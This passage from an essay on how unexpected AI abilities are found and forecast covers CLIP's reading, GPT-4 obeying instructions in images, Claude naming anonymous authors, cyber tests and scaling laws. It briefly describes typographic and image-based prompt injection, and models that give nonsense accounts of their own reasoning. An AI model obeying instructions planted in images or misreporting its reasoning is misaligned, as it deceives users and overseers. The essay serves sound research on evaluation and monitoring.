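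The later tests are more informative. When Google launched the model in November, Generative History's *The Sugar Loaf Test* described several days of work with early access to an updated version. Given the original instructions, this version nearly always copied "14 5" exactly, without the insertion that had started the investigation. When Humphries also asked it to interpret the entries, it got the weight right in all 20 attempts. A colleague, Lianne Leddy, then wrote a ledger that the model could not have seen in training, using an invented currency with four units and leaving out some figures. Gemini 3 was much better than GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 at working out the units and filling in the gaps.

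The handwriting result held up too. Humphries and Leddy put 50 documents through Gemini 3 ten times each, and it got 1.67% of characters and 4.42% of words wrong, according to Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*. American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?* mentions another historian who was stunned by a perfect transcription of the mathematician George Boole's notoriously difficult handwriting. Humphries later called the result "entirely predictable", although in October he had written that only a few months earlier he thought it was years away.

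### Naming the author of an unpublished text

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus 4.7, a new model from Anthropic, could identify her from writing she had never published. In one of the private tests she runs on new models, she pastes in a passage of her own and asks who wrote it. She wrote in a 17 April post, quoted in SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), that earlier models had usually answered with flattering wrong names.

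Opus 4.7 identified Piper as the author of a draft political column from only 125 words. It also named her when she tried a school progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel and an essay from a college application 15 years earlier, though it needed about 500 words of the novel. *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, her article in The Argument, describes how she checked the results. She used a private mode with no stored information about her, repeated the test through Anthropic's developer interface, and had a friend try it on another computer.

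Other writers soon got similar results. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, repeated the experiment a day after Piper's post, though he considers himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet. He later found that Opus 4.7 could also identify a second blogger, but not from much shorter extracts. When Megan McArdle of the Washington Post tried the opening of an unpublished science fiction novel, the model needed 1,132 words to identify her, according to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026). These results count against a reader's suggestion that Claude might name Piper simply because she was known for playing this guessing game.

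The model couldn't identify people who had published little under their own names. For one such person, a friend of Piper's, it guessed two other members of the same online chat group, one of them Piper. It seems to have picked up writing habits that the friends shared.

The ability was probably less sudden than it looked in Piper's test. ChatGPT also named her as the author of the film review and the college essay. Her test, like Park and colleagues' ranking score for CLIP, gives credit only when the right answer comes first, which can hide gradual progress.

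When Piper asked the models how they did it, their explanations were often nonsense. Claude, for example, claimed that people in effective altruism, a movement she is associated with, famously love the film she had reviewed. A model's explanation of an unexpected ability can be worthless even when the ability is easy to demonstrate.

### How much the developers knew

| Finding | When the model became available | When the finding became public | Who found it |
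|---|---|---|---|
| Written labels mislead CLIP | Announced January 2021 | 4 March 2021 | OpenAI's own researchers |
| Red circles direct CLIP | Announced January 2021, best version downloadable by April 2022 | April 2023 | University researchers |
| GPT-4 obeys writing in pictures | September 2023 | 4 October 2023 | Users |
| Veo 3 solves mazes and other visual tasks | Announced May 2025, open to developers in July | September 2025 | Researchers at Google DeepMind |
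| Gemini 3 makes sense of an old ledger | November 2025 | October 2025 | A historian |
| Claude Opus 4.7 names authors | April 2026 | 17 April 2026 | A journalist |

How quickly an ability was found seems to have depended a good deal on whether somebody already had a suitable test. Piper and Humphries had been giving each new model the same kind of task for some time, so they noticed quickly when one did better. In 2021 nobody had a standard test that involved drawing on a picture. The number of people trying a model probably matters too, since GPT-4 had a huge audience while CLIP mainly interested researchers.

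These dates don't show when the developers found out. OpenAI is most likely to have missed the red circle, because it had published long lists of tests on CLIP and had little reason to leave that one out. It knew about the ability behind the typographic attacks for some time before publishing it. It also knew that GPT-4 could read instructions in pictures, but may not have considered that strangers could supply the pictures. Anthropic could have been in any of these positions with Opus 4.7, because Piper's tests don't show what the company had tried.

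These cases need different remedies. More testing before release might have found the red circle. It wouldn't help when a company has already found an ability and kept it to itself, because outsiders then need the company to publish what it found. If a company knows about an ability but has overlooked a way to misuse it, repeating the test won't help either. Someone needs to think about who will use the model and what other people might show it.

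### The finds that nobody reports

These few published cases are too selective a sample to estimate how often models have undiscovered abilities. People write about striking successes but rarely about drawing on pictures to no effect. Someone who finds a way to misuse a model may also keep it secret.

The typical delay is probably longer than the published cases suggest, for a similar reason. An ability enters the table only once somebody has found it, so a table drawn up five years after release leaves out any ability that takes ten years to find.

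Some abilities will never be found, because companies withdraw old models. Veo 2 became generally available in April 2025, and Google's list of changes to Flow records its deprecation on 2 March 2026, less than a year later. Oxford researchers were able to discover CLIP's red-circle ability 27 months after its release because anyone could still download the model. If OpenAI had offered CLIP only through a website and closed it after a year, they could not have tested it.

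Selection also makes individual finds look more impressive than they are. A person who reads hundreds of transcriptions will remember the one with a brilliant mistake. Humphries noticed the sugar loaf for that reason, and the insertion mostly did not recur under the same instructions. The ledger he invented is stronger evidence because he decided on the task and the scoring first, then ran the task 25 times on each model and counted all the results.

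In principle, researchers could roughly estimate how many of a model's abilities remain unfound. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals in two rounds and counting how many turn up in both. Suppose two teams search a model independently and each finds 20 abilities, five of which are on both lists. The same method would estimate a total of 20 × 20 / 5, or 80, of which the teams have found 35. The estimate would be too low if both teams tend to find the same easy abilities, which seems very likely. The method also requires people to agree on what counts as one ability, since solving a maze and solving a larger maze could be counted as one or two.

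### Monitoring after release

In its 2021 model card for CLIP, OpenAI left it to deployers to study the model's abilities in context. Newer rules put more of this work on the developer. Companies can choose to follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, must always assess four kinds of large-scale risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. They also agree to look for other large-scale risks, do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, keep monitoring their models after release, and report serious incidents.

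Open-ended testing and monitoring are the parts most likely to catch an ability that nobody has listed. But the duties concern large-scale risks to society, and most of the abilities described here would probably fall below that level when first noticed. Monitoring only for serious incidents would have missed both the red circle and the loss of anonymity. A red circle that makes CLIP more likely to call a person a criminal is a serious problem for a company that uses CLIP to sort photographs of people, but it isn't a catastrophe. The loss of anonymity could affect far more people, but it seemed trivial on the day of Piper's post.

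## Could reading have been forecast, and can the next case be?

Forecasting a new ability means predicting whether it will appear, when, and how strong it will be. In 2020, someone who looked carefully at captioned web images could probably have predicted that CLIP would learn to read. Predicting when it would do so, and how well, would have been much harder, and the forecaster would first have had to think of asking about reading.

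### A forecast for 2020, worked out afterwards

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of CLIP's ability to read before that ability appeared. The forecast below is a reconstruction, and the works that supply its figures don't contain these calculations.

A forecaster could have started by looking through a sample of captioned images. Later counts found text in 37% to 55% of the images in two large web collections, but a precise count wasn't necessary. If only one caption in twenty repeated a word printed in its image, a random sample of 200 pairs would contain ten such captions on average, and the chance of it containing none would be less than one in 20,000. The forecaster could then easily have predicted that a model would learn to read, because the matching task rewards the use of any visible feature that helps match an image to its caption.

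The same method would have failed for CLIP's response to red circles. If one training image in 86,000 has such a mark, a person would have to look at about 260,000 images for a 95% chance of seeing one.

A forecaster who tested earlier image models would probably have found little ability to read and expected little from CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that three earlier systems that learned from free text had trained on only 100,000 to 200,000 images. Other researchers had used millions or billions of images, but with fixed lists of labels, 1,000 in one case and 18,291 in another.

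Predicting when CLIP would begin to read required an experiment that nobody had done in 2020. Park and colleagues later found that their CLIP models began to read after about 200 million samples. OpenAI trained CLIP for 32 passes over its 400 million pairs, or 12.8 billion samples. If the same figure applies, OpenAI's CLIP began to read halfway through the first pass, with more than 98% of its training left. For the version that took two weeks to train, that would be about five hours in, assuming a constant speed.

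Park and colleagues used 16,384 image-text pairs in each training step, and OpenAI used twice as many for CLIP. If the start of reading depends on the number of steps, the estimate for CLIP moves to the end of its first pass through its training data.

| Assumption about when reading starts | Samples CLIP had seen by then | Point in CLIP's training |
|---|---|---|
| After as many samples as in Park and colleagues' runs | 200 million | Halfway through pass 1 of 32 |
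| After as many training steps as in those runs | 400 million | End of pass 1 |
| After ten times as many samples | 2 billion | End of pass 5 |

CLIP trained for 64 times as long as the first estimate requires, so reading would still have appeared even if that estimate were much too low.

The estimate also fits the developers' memory of noticing the ability early. They chose many of CLIP's settings by experimenting with small versions trained for a single pass through the data. By these figures, even these versions could have begun to read, although they were smaller than Park and colleagues' models and used a different type of encoder.

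Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is a second, weaker clue. Park and colleagues found reading only in public CLIP models that scored above about 40%, and the best-known earlier system of this kind, from 2017, scored 11.5%. By this measure, no system that existed in 2020 had begun to read, so forecasters had no trend to extend.

A forecaster could have learned little from the sample of captions about how strong the ability would be. They might have guessed, correctly, that CLIP would read shop names better than house numbers, since captions seldom mention house numbers. But the captions gave them no basis for predicting a score of 90% on cropped words rather than 30%. OpenAI could have made a better forecast once it had trained a few small versions. It built a series of models with roughly 4, 16 and 64 times the computing power of the smallest, and scores on the rendered film-review sentences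 rose gradually with size.

This reconstruction makes reading look easier to forecast than it was. The 200 million samples and the 40% threshold come from work published in 2025. Park and colleagues used a different collection of images from OpenAI's, and they note that its filters may have let through many captions that repeat printed words. If such captions were rarer in OpenAI's data, CLIP would have started to read later. The 40% threshold is a correlation that the researchers found afterwards, and some of Lin and colleagues' models don't fit it.

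OpenAI could have run its own experiment to replace the borrowed timing. A trial run of 200 million samples would have been less than 2% of CLIP's full training, and testing whether saved copies of the model could read would have taken little extra work.

A more serious weakness is that the forecaster already knew which ability to ask about. The same reasoning also produces wrong forecasts, because a sample of captions is a much better guide to which abilities the training rewards than to which of them a model will learn. Captions such as "three dogs on the beach" reward counting, so a forecaster could have predicted that CLIP would learn to count, but its developers listed counting objects among its weaknesses.

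### Extending the loss curve

Researchers describe the steady fall in pretraining loss with a scaling law. A simple version is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and E is a floor that no amount of computing removes. A developer chooses the values of E, A and b that best fit the losses of small models.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on part of a programming test from models that had used no more than a thousandth.

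The report also includes a counterexample. In a test called hindsight neglect, models judge whether a bet was sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, the 2024 paper by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, suggests using the loss to forecast abilities. They found that language models with the same loss did about equally well on a range of tasks, even if they differed in size and in how much text they were trained on. A developer who knows the loss at which an ability appears can use the scaling law to estimate when a future model will reach it.

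But the developer can't measure the threshold until some model has crossed it, so the method is more useful to a company following others than to the first one to reach an ability. It could also help a company that trains small models for longer than usual, so that they reach a low loss before the large model does.

Park and colleagues plotted reading against training loss in this way, but their threshold would be difficult to transfer to CLIP, because two equally good models will have different contrastive losses if they train with different batch sizes. For example, a model that guesses blindly among N captions has a loss of ln N, which is about 9.7 for Park and colleagues' batches and 10.4 for CLIP's.

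### Counting data, comparing models and tuning early

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues studied whether the frequency of a concept in the training data predicts how well a model recognises it. They counted about 4,000 concepts in five collections of captioned images and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, including CLIP models. With each tenfold increase in frequency, performance rose by roughly the same amount. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a bird adds five points of accuracy, adding another five would take 10,000 examples in total.

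This is one of the few methods a developer can use before training anything. It suits things that have names, such as birds and aircraft. Reading is harder to count, because a caption that says "bakery" doesn't mention that the word is also painted over the door. Lin and colleagues therefore had to count the overlap between a caption and the words in its image, and they knew to look for it because CLIP could already read.

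Another method needs no training. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) took about a hundred public language models and summarised each one's results on standard tests in a few numbers. They then fitted S-shaped curves relating those numbers to performance on harder tasks. Using only the weaker models, they predicted fairly well how stronger ones would do, including on some tasks that other researchers had called emergent.

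Park and colleagues' comparison of 114 public CLIP models resembles this, with ImageNet accuracy as the only summary number. They described when reading appears but did not try to predict results for models they had set aside. The exceptions among Lin and colleagues' models show that a single number can mislead, because a model's training pictures can improve its reading while harming its recognition of objects. The method would not have helped forecast CLIP's reading in 2020, because there were hardly any similar models to compare.

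Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to predict when language models will gain an ability they don't yet have. When they gave models further training on a task, the ability appeared in weaker models than it did with prompts alone. With more training examples, it appeared in still weaker models. By fitting a curve to this shift, they could estimate when the ability would appear from prompts alone, in some cases for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

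Each step in CLIP's series of models is a fourfold increase in computing power. A forecast reaching that far would have given OpenAI some warning between one version and the next, but no public system in 2020 was within four times CLIP's computing power. OpenAI would also have needed a control to check that the practice examples weren't teaching the whole ability.

### How well forecasts have done

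In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed earlier results and found that performance closely followed a simple trend in the loss on only 39% of the tasks. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could also alter the trend completely. A developer who picks an ability at random therefore has no good reason to expect its curve to be easy to extend, though the method is still useful if the developer can tell which tasks it works for.

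*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports better results on a different problem. A model may do something harmful so rarely that a few thousand test questions never trigger it, but millions of users will. The researchers estimated the probability of the behaviour for each question and studied how the highest probabilities changed as they added questions. They could then forecast the risk for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tried. This addresses part of the problem of untried inputs, but only for behaviours that testers have already named.

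Evaluators often forecast a "time horizon" for models that carry out long tasks by themselves. This is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the horizon for cybersecurity tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded the projections again.

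The horizon grows 2.8 times in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and 5.9 times if it doubles every 4.7 months. The first forecast got the direction right and gave a rough idea of the speed, but it would have misled anyone who used it to decide how long a defence would last.

Some of these trends hold up well when researchers check the underlying data. METR calculated its time horizons as if its estimates of how long people take on each task were exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and allowing for uncertainty in those estimates never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain than the doubling time, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of five months, that equals about six months of progress.

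The check concerns errors in past measurements and can't show whether the trend will continue. Developers can change the trend by training models differently. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress accelerated on three of its four measures of capability around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The companies also began to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes.

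The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML, followed one straight line throughout. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. A forecaster who extended all four lines before the change would have been right only about WeirdML. To do better, they would have had to know what the companies were about to train their models to do.

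### When the loss falls faster

If abilities appear at particular levels of loss, a faster fall in loss leaves less time between the first signs of an ability and its arrival. This became a practical concern in November 2026, when OpenAI released its own loss figures. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most methods for giving models particular abilities use intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He therefore wants developers to track how well their models predict.

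For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how the lines are drawn, and a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as about four to ten times.

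To see what this could mean for a tester, suppose that some ability appears when the loss has fallen by another 0.05. (That number is invented.)

| How fast the loss falls | Time until the ability appears |
|---|---|
| 0.022 a year, the rate before 2026 | 27 months |
| Four times that rate | 7 months |
| 0.156 a year, the fitted rate since February 2026 | 4 months |
| Ten times the old rate | 3 months |

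AISI took five months to build its hardest test of hacking ability. At the old rate, it could then have used the test for nearly two years before the ability arrived, but at the fitted new rate, the ability would arrive before the test was ready.

The weak point in this argument is the link between loss and abilities. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Its models gained many abilities in that time, mostly from training after pretraining. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, a difference that a forecaster looking only at loss would not have expected because their losses were about the same.

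Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Loss should therefore have been a better guide to CLIP, which learned to read in a single stage of training, than it is to the models of 2026.

If abilities followed the loss closely, measures of capability should also have accelerated in early 2026. Techkoll reports that two broad indexes, from Epoch AI and METR, show no matching change. As a possible explanation, METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so test scores can improve without much change in the loss, and that the balance between the two has shifted over time.

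The acceleration may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once. If so, OpenAI may have improved quickly for a while because it was catching up, which would make the steep line a poor basis for forecasts. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had not levelled off beforehand.

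The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve could be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen code is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not fully correct for that. It is still reasonable to plan for a shorter warning, since little is lost if the planning proves unnecessary. But the figure of seven measures one company's loss over less than a year, not the rate at which new abilities will appear.

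### A sudden result in a cyber test

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a test in which a model has to break into a simulated company network by itself. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the builders did not deliberately add any weakness for the model to find. The results looked like a complete change from one model to the next. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test to last much longer.

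AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, a configuration error gave the models some extra access at the start, and no defenders were trying to stop them. These conditions matter for judging the danger to a real company, but they don't remove the contrast between the models.

Eleven successes out of eleven are good evidence that a model's true success rate is above about 76%, because a model below that rate would succeed eleven times in a row less than 5% of the time. They don't prove that the model always succeeds, but a change from nearly zero to above 76% is still very large for one model generation.

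The scoring may exaggerate the change, as it can when a model gets credit only for spelling a whole word correctly. If an attack had 32 independent steps, a model that got each step right 90% of the time would succeed in 3% of attempts, while one that got each step right 99% of the time would succeed in 72%. Real models can retry a failed step, so this is only a rough illustration.

Graded tests of the same two models support this interpretation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results from testing AI models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol already succeeded at some of these tasks.

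| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks) | 27% | 59% |

Most of the scores roughly doubled, and those on the easy tasks rose more than fourfold, an improvement large enough to show under any scoring method. But the older model already had the ability to some degree, and the Zero Energy results alone would not have shown that.

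AISI had seen before that measuring partial progress can give early warning. On an earlier, easier network, where a full attack took 32 steps, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Counting only complete attacks would have hidden the fact that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway on average.

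A pass-or-fail score also hides any progress models make once they always succeed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have perfect records on Zero Energy, but the median time for a successful attack fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, and the cost fell from $429 to $168. That difference matters more than the success rate to someone who wants to know how many attackers could afford such a model.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI regards the growth in cyberattack ability as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, and doesn't think developers are explicitly training for it. On that view, hacking resembles CLIP's reading, except that people were already watching for it. OpenAI had defined a "Critical" level of cyber ability, and after early tests of Astra it announced, before release, that it could not rule out that level.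 The list of abilities to watch for had worked, but people were still surprised by how soon this one arrived.

### Is it harder to list abilities or to extend curves?

Nearly every forecasting method described here requires the forecaster to identify an ability before counting examples of it, fitting a curve to it or tuning a small model on it. This is the main reason to think that listing abilities is the harder part of forecasting. Forecasters can also find the error in a bad curve at the next measurement, but they won't be measuring an ability that is missing from their list.

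Directing a model's attention by drawing a red circle on the picture was easy to test once somebody had thought of it, but it isn't an obvious entry on a list of abilities to look for. People who write such lists tend to include things that humans do and have words for.

On the other hand, researchers already had reading in mind as an ability to test. Singh and colleagues had built a test of it in 2019, but they had difficulty judging what training could produce. Similarly, evaluators of cyber abilities had named the ability, defined its dangerous level and measured its trend, and the trend still misled them. When OpenAI published its loss figures, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, even though the abilities on such a chart all had names already.

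People who worry mainly about catastrophes have another reason to see curves as the harder part. Specialists have spent years listing the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and only a few are known. For these, the timing of a warning matters much more, whether it comes three months or two years ahead. This argument is weaker for privacy or fairness, where the harm may come from an ability that looks trivial.

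Language models can now invent thousands of test tasks, which could help developers leave fewer abilities off the list, but a longer list requires more accurate forecasts. Suppose a list has 1,000 candidate abilities, 20 of which will appear in the next model, and a method judges each candidate correctly 95% of the time. It will flag 19 of the 20, along with 49 that won't appear, so almost three-quarters of its warnings will be false. No published method is known to come close to that accuracy across so many different abilities. The developer could follow up all 68 warnings with quick tests, but probably couldn't build a five-month test for each.

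For CLIP, listing reading as a possible ability was easier than connecting it to the captions, at least for anyone who knew Singh and colleagues' work. Making that connection did not require a longer list or a better curve. In the case of the red circle, a forecaster would have failed at the first step, listing the ability.

An experiment could measure the two kinds of error separately. Before anyone trained a model on a collection of data, one team would examine the data and write down which abilities it expected, after how many samples and at what score. The team would also name abilities it expected to be absent, so that it couldn't succeed by predicting everything. A second team, which had not seen the predictions, would then search the trained model for anything it could do. Abilities only the second team had thought of would count as failures of the list, and wrong sample counts or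 scores for the others would count as failures of the curves. Park and colleagues' models are small enough that several research groups could run the experiment with models of that size.
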